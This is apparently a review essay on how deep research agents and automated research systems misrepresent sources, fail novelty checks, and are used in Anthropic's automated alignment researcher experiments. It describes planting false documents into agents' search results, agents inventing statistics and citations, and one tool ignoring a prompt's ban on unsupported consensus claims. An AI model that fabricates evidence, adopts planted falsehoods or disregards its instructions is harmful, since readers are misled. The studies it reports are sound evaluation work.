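In the simplest design, which Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, describe, one agent repeatedly searches the web and opens pages, then stops and writes its report. Larger systems divide the work:

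- A searcher runs queries and reduces the pages it finds to extracts or short summaries.
- A researcher combines these into notes with citations.
- An orchestrator hands out the tasks, collects the notes and writes the final report.

Some systems add a planner, which outlines the report, or a reporter, which drafts its chapters. Each step condenses the information, and the orchestrator may never see the original pages. If a note leaves out a condition on a result, the orchestrator may have no way to detect the omission.

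Yu and colleagues list three ways the writing goes wrong. Agents overlook conflicts between sources, fill gaps in the evidence from memory, and drift from the question.

### Tracing errors to the agent that made them

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan et al., 2026) traces each error in a system to the agent that introduced it. It studies AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the top three open-source systems on a public leaderboard in May 2026, and sorts their errors into four types.

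| Error | What goes wrong | Example from AI-Q |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The agent's input doesn't fully support the sentence | A summary says a US Space Force office will share data with NASA, which none of the retrieved pages mention |
| Uncited input reliance | The sentence depends on input that had no citation | A claim about interpreting investment models comes from a note without a source |
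| Uncited output | The input had a citation, but the sentence has none | The report paraphrases Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter without citing it |
| Insufficient citations | The sentence cites only some of the sources it needs | A note cites a press release for a $1 billion investment, but a percentage in the same sentence came from elsewhere |

The method compares each agent's output only with the material that agent received. A language model, GPT-5 mini, takes one sentence at a time:

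1. It looks for passages in the input that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination.
2. It removes the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is uncited input reliance.
3. It looks for citations in the sentence itself or nearby. If there are none, the error is uncited output.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations the sentence also carries. If these no longer support the sentence, its citations are insufficient.

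Extracts copied from a page get a simpler test of whether the whole page supports them.

The team ran each system on 20 research tasks and sampled up to ten items per agent per task, which gave between 110 and 200 for each agent. These are the shares with mistakes:

| Output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from a single page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summaries of a single page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
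| Summaries of several pages | 62.0% | – | – |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter's draft | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator's report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The gap between 3.8% and 70.8% in AI-Q exaggerates how hard it is to combine sources, because copying an extract leaves little room for error and AI-Q's researcher ran on a small model, Nemotron Nano 30B. MS-Agent is a better comparison. Its searcher used GPT-5 nano and made mistakes in 0.9% of its single-page summaries. Its researcher used a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, but made mistakes in 46.6% of its notes. Most of those mistakes were hallucinations, so combining sources does seem to be hard in itself.

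The choice of model matters too. AI-Q's orchestrator ran on GPT-5.2 and MS-Agent's on GPT-5. TrajectoryKit used the much smaller gpt-oss-20b throughout, and its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

To check the judge, people labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q, and the judge's labels matched theirs for 76%. That agreement is too low to rely on the judge's label for any one sentence, but this level of disagreement probably can't explain a difference as large as the one within MS-Agent.

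Hirsch and colleagues then worked backwards from the finished reports, first measuring citation recall, the share of sentences needing a citation that were supported by the sources they cited. Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent's score is low partly because its reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes, which mean nothing to a reader.

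Tracing AI-Q's final errors back from the report attributed 84.7% to the orchestrator and only 14.8% to the researcher, even though the researcher made mistakes far more often. One reason is that many of the researcher's notes never reach the report. But the tracing also stops at the first faulty agent, so if both agents got a sentence wrong, the error is counted only against the orchestrator. Fixing the orchestrator alone would therefore probably remove fewer than 84.7% of the errors.

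About 31% of AI-Q's final errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation errors. The Space Force claim shows how a hallucination can reach the final report. AI-Q's search tool returned a made-up commitment to share data, the researcher agent repeated it with links to real articles, and the orchestrator agent kept those links when it summarised the researcher's note. Both agents reported their input accurately, so checking their output against that input doesn't reveal the error.

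In another case the researcher invented commands for a Google cloud service. The orchestrator replaced them with a vague statement that the service could do the job, which is harder to recognise as false.

The team tried two fixes for AI-Q on 50 tasks. One replaced the researcher's notes with the extracts they were based on. The other told the orchestrator "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations".

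| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant to their sentences. Both repairs needed few resources and left report quality about the same. The gain in recall is uncertain because each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points. About 30% of the sentences that needed support still lacked it.

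### Working links and unsupported claims

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, found the same weakness in a wider range of models. They ran 14 models as deep research agents on 130 questions, opened the links, and had a language model judge whether each page was relevant and whether it supported the claim.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
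|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The figures in the last column may be too harsh. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. The judge also failed any claim it was unsure about. But even if half the failures were false alarms, about a quarter of GPT-5.4's citations would still not support their claims.

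When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from two to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The team attributes the drop to information overload. Another possible cause is that an agent with more material writes a more ambitious report, with claims that are harder to support. In either case, searching more to find missing work may make the report less accurate.

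Dead links are a smaller problem and are easier to fix. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten systems cited. They counted a dead address as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it.

| System | Dead addresses | Of all addresses, probably invented |
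|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Eight models with ordinary web search | 5.4–8.8% | 3.0–8.8% |

The archive is incomplete, so some of the "invented" addresses may once have worked. Rao and colleagues also report that deep research agents invent addresses more often than ordinary search models (10.7% against 4.8%). This difference comes entirely from Google's agent, which supplied almost three-quarters of the deep research addresses. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than the ordinary search models' average.

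When the team gave three models a tool for testing links, each model's share of dead links fell below 1%, with GPT-5.1's falling from 16.0% to 0.6%. The much smaller GPT-5 nano also used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged. A link checker only tests whether a page exists, so it would not catch the failures in the last column of Onweller and colleagues' results.

### Planted false documents

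An agent can also be wrong because it accurately reports a false source. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, wrote false documents for 100 research tasks and added them to the search results of two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker. They ran each system on three models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. They counted a report as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

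| Condition | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| No false document | 0% |
| One false document | 54.7% |
| Three, in the style of a paper | 61.0% |
| The same, in the style of a social media post | 37.5% |
| Added before the research began | 40.5% |
| Added during the research | 44.2% |
| Added just before the final writing | 85.5% |

Timing probably matters because later searches can turn up evidence against a falsehood found early, but not against one found just before the agent starts writing. The effect of style is a concern for alignment because much of the theory appears in forum posts. An agent that trusts anything laid out like a paper might prefer a false preprint to a sound post, although Zhu and colleagues didn't test true and false documents against each other in this way.

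The models could recognise these documents as false. The team had kept only documents that five models with search tools, including all three used in the agents, had each judged false in a separate check. The same models still accepted many of the documents' conclusions in the middle of a long task.

Asking for verification helped only partly. The team told the DeerFlow agent to treat sources as unverified and had a second agent check the finished report claim by claim. Together, these measures cut the adoption rate from 60–76% to 15–62%, depending on the model. With Intern-S1-Pro, the combination did slightly worse than either measure alone, perhaps because the second agent searched the same contaminated results.

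Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system, adopted a false conclusion in 54% of reports when it received three documents supposedly from prestigious institutions, but in 8% when the institutions were obscure. The researchers had to supply these documents as local files, which an agent may reasonably trust more than a web page.

These rates apply once an agent has encountered a false document, and nobody knows how often agents encounter one in practice. Google's AI Overview has encountered some, since it cited articles from the fake philosophy journals that Richardson found.

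### How a citation misrepresents its source

*How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2026) divides incorrect citations into nine categories, which help distinguish three easily confused faults.

In wrong attribution, which Liu and colleagues call "No Evidence", the source doesn't contain the claim at all. For example, one electronics paper cites a study of moth pheromones. A fault in the system that resolves DOIs had led thousands of unrelated papers to cite that study.

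Overgeneralisation widens a real finding, for example by turning a result about Twitter into a claim about all social media.

A lost qualification is a condition that the source states and the citing sentence omits. It has no category of its own. The citation counts as an overgeneralisation if the omission makes the claim too broad, and as "Partial Evidence" if the source supports only part of the resulting claim.

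The following hypothetical example uses the imaginary paper on weak supervisors. The "gap" is the same measure as in Anthropic's experiment on weak supervision. Every stage after the first cites the paper correctly.

| Stage | Text | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | We trained a student model with 1 billion parameters. Training on a weaker model's labels recovered 80% of the gap on two of three tasks. We did not test larger models. | |
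| Searcher's extract | Training on a weaker model's labels recovered 80% of the gap on two of three tasks. | Loses the size of the model |
| Researcher's note | Training on a weaker model's labels recovers most of the gap. | Loses the third task |
| Final report | Weaker models can reliably supervise stronger ones. | Turns one result into a general claim |

The final sentence overgeneralises, and a careful comparison with the paper would show this. The loss of the model's size is harder to catch. The extract passes Hirsch and colleagues' test for extracts because the paper supports every word of it. The later agents never received the size, so comparing their work with their input can't reveal that it is missing.

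If the orchestrator had copied the extract into the report, the sentence would have been true and correctly cited, but a reader could still have taken it as evidence about the largest models. To catch this, a checker has to list the conditions the paper puts on its result and check whether the report includes them. Model size can matter a great deal in alignment. For example, Anthropic's result on weak supervision did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

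Language models are good at spotting wrong attribution but much weaker at naming the subtler faults. Liu and colleagues tested eight models on 1,453 citations, most of the incorrect ones written or altered on purpose. These are the F1 scores of two recent models:

| Category | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Correct citation | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Overgeneralisation | 0.53 | 0.30 |
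| Partial evidence | 0.28 | 0.19 |

A low score in the last two rows doesn't always mean that the model accepted a bad citation, because it may have rejected the citation for the wrong reason. Liu and colleagues also give GPT-6.1 Sol a score of 0.93 for simply telling correct citations from incorrect ones, but that score and the table can't both be right. The score is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect citations. With 0.82 for correct citations, the average could be at most 0.91, even if the model scored perfectly on incorrect ones.

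### Newer models

The agents in the studies by Hirsch, Onweller, Rao and Zhu ran on models that are now at least a generation old. Related studies have tested newer models but didn't trace errors from one agent to the next.

Newer models quote and cite real sources much more reliably than older ones. When *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested models on medical questions, Claude Opus 5 attached a word-for-word quotation to 98% of its claims and Gemini 3.8 Flash to all of them, compared with 34% for the older GPT-4.1 mini. A quotation makes a claim quicker to check, but the quoted text may not support it. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) reports that all 44 references from ChatGPT Pro 5.5 were correct in the one project where the team tried that model.

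AI tools have improved less at interpreting sources than at citing them. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tools with a published human review of 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern. The tools invented no references in the scored searches. When given all the articles, Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol) and Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5) quoted them word for word. But Codex misclassified 79% of the articles that mention the plume only in passing as substantial discussions of it, and Claude Code misclassified 40%. Google's NotebookLM asserted "absolute consensus" on one point, although the prompt had forbidden claims of consensus without evidence.

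*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested still newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable. On questions from newly accepted papers, the models claimed 43 times that an existing paper answered the question or came very close, and 34 of these claims were wrong. When Zyskind had the models check the cited papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. As with the planted documents, the models missed errors while writing that they could find in a separate check. Checking each important citation separately therefore looks more promising than telling an agent to be careful.

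### The strongest results for literature tools

The best evidence in favour of these tools comes from OpenScholar, a system from the research institute Ai2 that retrieves passages from papers before it answers. *OpenScholar* (2024) compared the system's answers with 108 written by experts. Other experts preferred OpenScholar's answer 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o, and 51% of the time when it used a small model the team had trained. They preferred the answer from GPT-4o without retrieval only 31% of the time. *Nature* has since accepted the work, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026).

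Longer answers may explain part of the result. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* reports that answers from OpenScholar's two versions averaged 706 and 1,447 words, while the experts' averaged 424. It also reports that the team attributes the advantage mainly to broader and deeper coverage. Experts with more time and space might have covered as much. According to Nature Asia (2026), the team says such systems can't fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

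Agents still struggle to find the literature, but better access helps. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best agent retrieved 21% of the papers experts cited, and a repeat with newer agents reached only 25%. By logging in to a university library, Al Kalbani and colleagues raised the number of articles Codex found from 42 to 82 and the number Claude Code found from 15 to 79. Most alignment research is free to read, so paywalls should matter less there.

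Human authors also misrepresent their sources. Liu and colleagues cite a 2015 review by Jergas and Baethge, which estimated that 25.4% of citations in medical journals misreport the source and that 11.9% do so seriously. Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate in Onweller and colleagues' test was 23.2%, close to the human figure, though the two studies used different standards and covered different subjects. The other ten leading models in that test had failure rates between 31% and 61%.

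## Novelty checks in automated research systems

Automated research systems can generate far more ideas than they can test, so most use a novelty check to screen out old ones. If the check passes an old idea, the system wastes experiments on a question that others have answered. The check can also reject a new idea, which the system then drops, probably without anyone noticing.

### The first AI Scientist

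In 2024, the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI released the AI Scientist, a system that generates machine learning ideas, runs experiments and writes papers about them. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) describes the system's novelty check. A language model reads the idea and writes a search query for Semantic Scholar. It receives the top ten results with their abstracts, then either searches again or decides whether the idea is novel. It can retrieve at most 100 results over ten rounds.

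The prompt instructs the model to be "a harsh critic for novelty", but also to call an idea novel if enough searching turns up no paper that overlaps significantly. A failed search therefore counts in the idea's favour. The prompt also includes the advice that queries work best if the model can recall a paper's exact name or authors, which doesn't help it find a paper it has never encountered.

Accounts differ on what happens if the model reaches no verdict in ten rounds. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky et al., 2025) says the system then treats the idea as novel. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2026) says it rejects the idea by default. The second account is more likely to be right, because Liu and colleagues ran the whole check, whereas Shahid and colleagues tested only its prompt.

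The AI Scientist's novelty check did badly in an early independent test. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, ran the system with GPT-4o on energy-efficient recommender systems. The check passed all 12 ideas as novel, ten generated by the system and two supplied by the team, although at least four were already known. One of these was micro-batching for stochastic gradient descent, a training technique that processes examples in small groups.

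A coverage gap can't explain all of this. One of the supplied ideas was "e-fold cross-validation", a way to test models with less computation. Semantic Scholar had papers that used that exact name, but the AI Scientist's manuscript on the idea cited none of them. Papoyan (2025) repeated the experiment in *AI Scientist in Practice*, and the system accepted as novel four of five ideas that Papoyan considered already known. Both tests were small and used a model from 2024, so they are weak evidence about current systems.

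### Disguised papers

Liu and colleagues carried out a much larger test. They ran seven existing checks, and one of their own called ClaimNov, on 1,060 proposals:

- 400 were disguised versions of 100 papers from the ICML 2026 conference.
- 400 were AI-generated ideas that researchers later realised, at least in part.
- 160 were rewritten conference submissions in which a reviewer had said that one contribution was already in an earlier paper.
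- 100 were later-realised ideas with one old contribution added.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the disguises at four levels:

1. It changed "we did" to "we propose" and kept the technical content.
2. It paraphrased everything in new vocabulary.
3. It gave the work a different motivation, reordered the contributions and dropped the method's name.
4. It started from a different problem and removed specific numbers, so that a hurried reader would take the proposal for an unrelated idea.

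To get the later-realised ideas, the team had Sonnet write 3,000 ideas based on 30 recent papers. Claude Opus 4.6 then looked for ideas with at least one contribution that appeared in papers after March 2026 and none that appeared in the earlier papers used for comparison. Rejecting one of these ideas counts as a false alarm.

Every check searched a fixed pool of papers. For a disguised paper, the pool held the original and up to 19 similar earlier papers. The team dropped five originals that had no similar earlier papers, which left 380 disguises. Sonnet 4.6 also judged the results in every check that needed a judge. Its training data ended before the ICML papers came out, so it could not recognise them from memory.

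| Check | Disguised papers rejected | The same, with the original removed from the pool | Later-realised ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si, Yang and Hashimoto's filter | 100% | 94% | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist, first version | 100% | 24% | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent | 97% | 8% | 3.8% |
| AI Scientist, second version | 95% | 31% | 39.2% |
| ResearchAgent | 89% | 68% | 98.5% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 22% | 0% | 0.0% |
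| ScholarEval | 0% | 0% | 0.0% |
| ClaimNov | 97% | 5% | 1.5% |

The level of disguise made little difference, except to AutoResearchClaw, which compares words. It caught 90 of 100 papers at the first level and none at the others.

Catching every copy is easy for a check that rejects nearly everything, as Si, Yang and Hashimoto's filter did. Liu and colleagues therefore subtract one rate from the other:

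informedness = share of disguised papers rejected − share of later-realised ideas rejected.

A check scores 0 if it rejects everything or nothing. The filter scores 0.04, the first AI Scientist 0.48, CoI-Agent 0.93 and ClaimNov 0.95.

Suppose a system generates 100 ideas, of which 20 are old. At these rates, the first AI Scientist's check would remove all 20 old ideas, but also about 41 of the 80 new ones. CoI-Agent's check would let through about one old idea and reject about three new ones. The second result is much better unless each experiment is very expensive.

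Most of the checks that caught nearly all the copies also rejected many good ideas, but CoI-Agent avoided this trade-off. Its prompt sets a standard close to plagiarism, so it rejects an idea only if some paper is almost identical. Results also depend on the cutoff, which the team had to choose for ResearchAgent, ScholarEval and the second AI Scientist because these systems don't set their own. With the best possible cutoff, ScholarEval would have caught 94% of the copies and rejected 29.5% of the later-realised ideas.

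The first AI Scientist's novelty check was far too lenient in 2025 but too strict in this test, after the team gave it a newer judge and replaced its keyword search with one that compares meanings. Zyskind similarly found that recent models often classify new research as old.

The false-alarm rates are uncertain because Opus mislabelled some ideas. People who read 45 of the later-realised ideas judged that 17 had already been done. Of the 28 they confirmed as new, the filter rejected 24, the first AI Scientist 11, ClaimNov two and CoI-Agent none, so the differences between the checks are probably real.

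### Checking claim by claim

Most papers combine new contributions with old ones, so an idea can be worth testing even if part of it is familiar. ClaimNov tries to separate the parts:

1. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, extracts up to four claims from the proposal. It labels each as a problem, a method, a resource or a result.
2. The software finds the most similar claims of the same type in the pool.
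3. GPT-4o-mini rates from 1 to 5 how fully each earlier claim covers the new one.
4. Sonnet 4.6 reads the ratings and abstracts, then decides whether any single paper tackles the same core problem with the same core approach.

ClaimNov rejected 367 of the 380 disguised papers (97%) and named the original in 366 cases. Its false-alarm rate was 1.5%, compared with 11.8% when Sonnet read the nearest abstracts without the ratings. When one old central claim was enough for rejection, ClaimNov caught every disguised paper but also rejected 56.8% of the ideas that were later realised.

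ClaimNov's advantage over CoI-Agent on whole proposals is small enough to be due to chance, but it is clearer on ideas that mix old and new contributions. Of the 100 new ideas with an old contribution added, ClaimNov kept 91, CoI-Agent kept 76, and the first AI Scientist kept 18.

The 97% figure probably overstates how well ClaimNov would work in practice. In pools of about 200 papers, it caught only 28 of 40 papers at the hardest level of disguise, down from 35 in the small pools. A bigger problem is that an AI system seldom restates one paper's whole abstract and is more likely to arrive at an old idea independently and describe it in its own way. Opus matched 837 of the 3,000 generated ideas to a paper that already contained them. The team measured ClaimNov's verdicts on 407 of these, and ClaimNov rejected only 18%. Opus's matches are unreliable, but human judgements also suggest that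 ClaimNov misses most old ideas. People read 60 generated ideas and judged that 26 had already been done. ClaimNov rejected one of the 26, although for nine of them the team used a slightly simpler version.

### Ideas spread over several papers

Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, tested ten novelty-scoring systems without needing anyone to label papers as novel. They assume that a paper is novel only relative to a body of earlier work, so adding a copy of the paper to that body should lower its novelty score. They tried this with up to 100 papers from each of ten areas of AI research.

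| System | Score fell after adding an exact copy | After adding a paraphrase | After adding a quarter of the claims, each to a different paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest paper | 100% | 99% | 66% |
| AI Scientist's judge | 70% | 73% | 50% |
| RAG-Novelty | 28% | 26% | 24% |

The simplest of these systems, which turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how far the paper is from its nearest neighbour, did best. The AI Scientist's judge did no better than chance when the claims were scattered. It ran on the older GPT-4o-mini, which may explain why it missed copies that the same judge caught when it ran on Sonnet 4.6. OpenNovelty, which compares contributions with earlier papers and cites its evidence, recognised every exact copy and 76–78% of the papers whose claims were all scattered. It raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered papers.

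Liu and Zhai also found that human novelty scores are a poor standard for testing automated novelty checks. They used conference papers whose reviewers agreed that novelty was very high or very low. These ratings matched the accept-or-reject decision at least 93.5% of the time, so reviewers may largely have been rating quality. RAG-Novelty agreed with the reviewers far better than any other system, yet it usually failed to react to an exact copy.

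Experts can disagree about novelty even when they compare an idea with the same papers. Two experts in the study by Shahid and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In half of their eight disagreements, one expert had overlooked a detail in a paper.

### When the original is missing

Liu and colleagues tested every disguised paper a second time with the original removed from the pool. The correct verdict was then "novel", because nothing left in the pool contained the idea. This second test shows whether a check had rejected the proposal because it found the original. Si, Yang and Hashimoto's filter still rejected 94% of the proposals, so the original had hardly affected its verdicts. ClaimNov's rejections fell from 97% to 5%, the largest drop of any check.

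That drop is a sign of a good check, but it also means ClaimNov labeled 95% of these already published ideas as new, because it had no access to the missing papers.

None of these studies tested ideas from forum posts, so what follows is an inference, though a fairly safe one. If an alignment idea has appeared only on a forum and the index doesn't hold the post, the check is in the same position as ClaimNov without the original. Even a check that works perfectly on its index will pass the idea as new. Theoretical work is probably the most exposed to this error.

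Better judgement can't make up for missing sources. If the index holds a share *c* of the relevant earlier work and the check recognises a share *r* of what it holds, then

share of old ideas caught = *c* × *r*.

Suppose the index covers 60% of existing work, a figure invented for illustration, and the check catches 97% of the old ideas in the index, the figure for ClaimNov. The check then catches 58% of all old ideas. A perfect check would raise this only to 60%, but extending the index to 90% of existing work would raise it to 87%.

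The judge might recall a forum post from its training data, but recall helped very little in the audit. Without a pool to search, Sonnet 4.6 named the earlier paper that a reviewer had pointed to in at most one of 160 cases, even though those papers were old enough to be in its training data. A check is more likely to find the post's idea if a later arXiv paper repeats it, or if the system also searches the open web.

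When a novelty check passes an old idea, an automated alignment researcher may run the experiment and write a paper that presents the idea as new. If scholarly databases index that paper, later novelty checks will find it instead of the forum post where the idea first appeared, and the original author will lose the credit. The paper may also repeat a mistake that commenters on the post had already explained.

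### When repeating work is useful

Repeating an experiment is often worthwhile. A replication tests whether a result holds up, and in alignment research it can show whether a finding on an old, small model also applies to a newer one. Even an accidental repeat provides evidence if the agent chose its methods without knowing the earlier work. But somebody has to recognise it as a repeat, or nobody will compare the two results.

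Some accidental repeats also cost too little to matter. Beel and colleagues spent about $6 in model fees and three and a half hours of human work on each manuscript. Experiments on large models cost far more, and a repeat matters when it takes the place of a new experiment.

A novelty check that discards old ideas would block useful replications along with wasteful ones. ClaimNov names the earlier paper when it rejects a proposal, so a system could pass that paper to the agent and let it decide whether the result needs replicating.

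## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers and their literature survey

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme. It describes a team of automated alignment researchers (AARs) that looks for ways to train small language models to misbehave less. The team starts from a machine-written survey of the literature and normally has no novelty check, and the best methods are chosen by benchmark score. The paper includes some of the AARs' own writing, so readers can check their references against the sources.

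### How the system works

Each run deals with one alignment failure, such as sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief. Four librarian agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 first search the web. One covers general methods of safety training, another covers methods and benchmarks for the particular failure, a third covers its causes and how researchers measure it, and the fourth covers recent related work.

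The librarians write their findings into a shared survey. Each entry is a short guide to reproducing a method. It gives the main idea, when the method should help, the training objective and a step-by-step recipe.

Five AARs, running on the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, then work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeats the same loop:

1. It reads the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, searches the web again and ranks a few possible methods.
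2. It describes its first choice in a mini-paper, which must cite at least five works and contains no results.
3. Two monitors inspect the code and the mini-paper.
4. If they approve, it trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model, and the AAR posts the result to a forum that all five can read.

AARs can also add entries to the survey during the run, so the agents that rely on the survey write part of it.

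The score is based on how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closes. For each benchmark,

share of gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score. The evaluator takes the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third therefore scores zero.

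### Results on ten alignment failures

The AARs proposed 1,601 methods. For each failure, the table gives the best result and the most common type of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, preference optimisation trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and self-distillation trains it to match the answers it gives under better conditions.

| Failure | Methods | Gap closed by the best | Most common type of training |
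|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% | Preference optimisation (100%) |
| Deception | 162 | 82% | Supervised fine-tuning (90%) |
| Prompt injection | 149 | 79% | Supervised fine-tuning (94%) |
| Jailbreaks | 150 | 67% | Supervised fine-tuning (59%) |
| Social bias | 169 | 60% | Preference optimisation (61%) |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | Supervised fine-tuning (96%) |
| Power seeking | 125 | 41% | Preference optimisation (95%) |
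| Hallucination | 200 | 40% | Supervised fine-tuning (88%) |
| Concealing uncertainty | 177 | 39% | Supervised fine-tuning (51%) |
| Sycophancy | 216 | 26% | Self-distillation (98%) |

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the AARs had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The methods helped in almost every test with Petri, an open-source tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

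Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with technical AI safety experience to propose methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The AARs' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favours the AARs, because the human researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the AARs' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic reports in its summary that the AARs closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%. The 20% is probably an average, since the best human idea that preserved the model's other abilities closed at least half of the gap.

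The methods reduced general ability somewhat. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed the capability check because it can only detect drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. The claims in the arXiv version are more cautious. Its title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, omits the word "reliably", and its abstract describes the methods as "largely preserving general capability".

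The team lists other limits. Benchmarks and automated audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and the results may not extend to open-ended research. Nobody tested whether the gains survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. The 28 participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers.

### How much the survey helped

Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy experiment with parts of the system removed to find out which parts mattered. They compared the best result among the first 150 scored methods from each version.

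| Internet | Literature survey | Shared forum | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 29.4% |
| No | No | Yes | 20.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 17.1% |

The second and third rows differ only in whether the AARs had a survey. Without internet access, AARs with a survey closed 29.4% of the gap and AARs without one closed 20.7%. The AARs without a survey still had what Claude Opus 4.8 had learned about the literature in training, so the difference measures what the survey added to that knowledge.

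Each row is a single run, however. In the first two rows, removing internet access raised the result by six points. Web access seems unlikely to do that much harm, so chance may explain much of the difference. Chen and colleagues report that repeated runs of the same condition differed by more than the gaps in the table. The survey may well have helped, but this experiment is weak evidence that it did.

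The experiment also didn't compare an accurate survey with a faulty one. A survey could raise the score by pointing AARs towards a few productive methods even if many of its details were wrong.

### Convergence on the dominant literature

In most runs, the AARs settled on one type of training. In seven of the ten failures, a single type accounted for at least 88% of methods. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature. For sycophancy, they write that 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a 2023 paper by Jerry Wei and colleagues.

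The methods were less alike than the 98% figure suggests. It matches the share of sycophancy methods that mainly used self-distillation, a broad category of training. Many of these methods also changed the model's internal activations to produce better answers for it to learn from. Some may not be based directly on Wei and colleagues' paper. In a mini-paper on deception, an AAR says Wei and colleagues used templated synthetic prompts, whereas its own method used the model's answers.

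There is good evidence that self-distillation was a sensible choice for sycophancy. In separate runs, Chen and colleagues restricted what the AARs could try:

| Permitted training | Best result over the full run |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
| No restriction on the type of training | 26.4% |

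These are single runs too, but the jump from 4.5% to 18.7% is large. AARs also abandoned a popular method when another did better. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, they switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation about midway through the run.

The main evidence against convergence comes from two runs in which an AI judge had to rate an idea as surprising before an automated alignment researcher could test it. On sycophancy, the best result rose from 23% to 34%, but the winning method did worse in the Petri conversations and was barely safer than the untrained model. On power seeking, the benchmark result stayed at 41%, but the method did much better in the Petri conversations. The usual search had therefore missed at least one good approach to power seeking.

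When five AARs working on jailbreaks each started from a different human idea, their methods were more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods and the final score didn't improve. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a similar attempt in Anthropic's earlier experiment on weak supervision, where each of nine agents got a slightly different starting prompt so that they wouldn't pursue nearly identical ideas.

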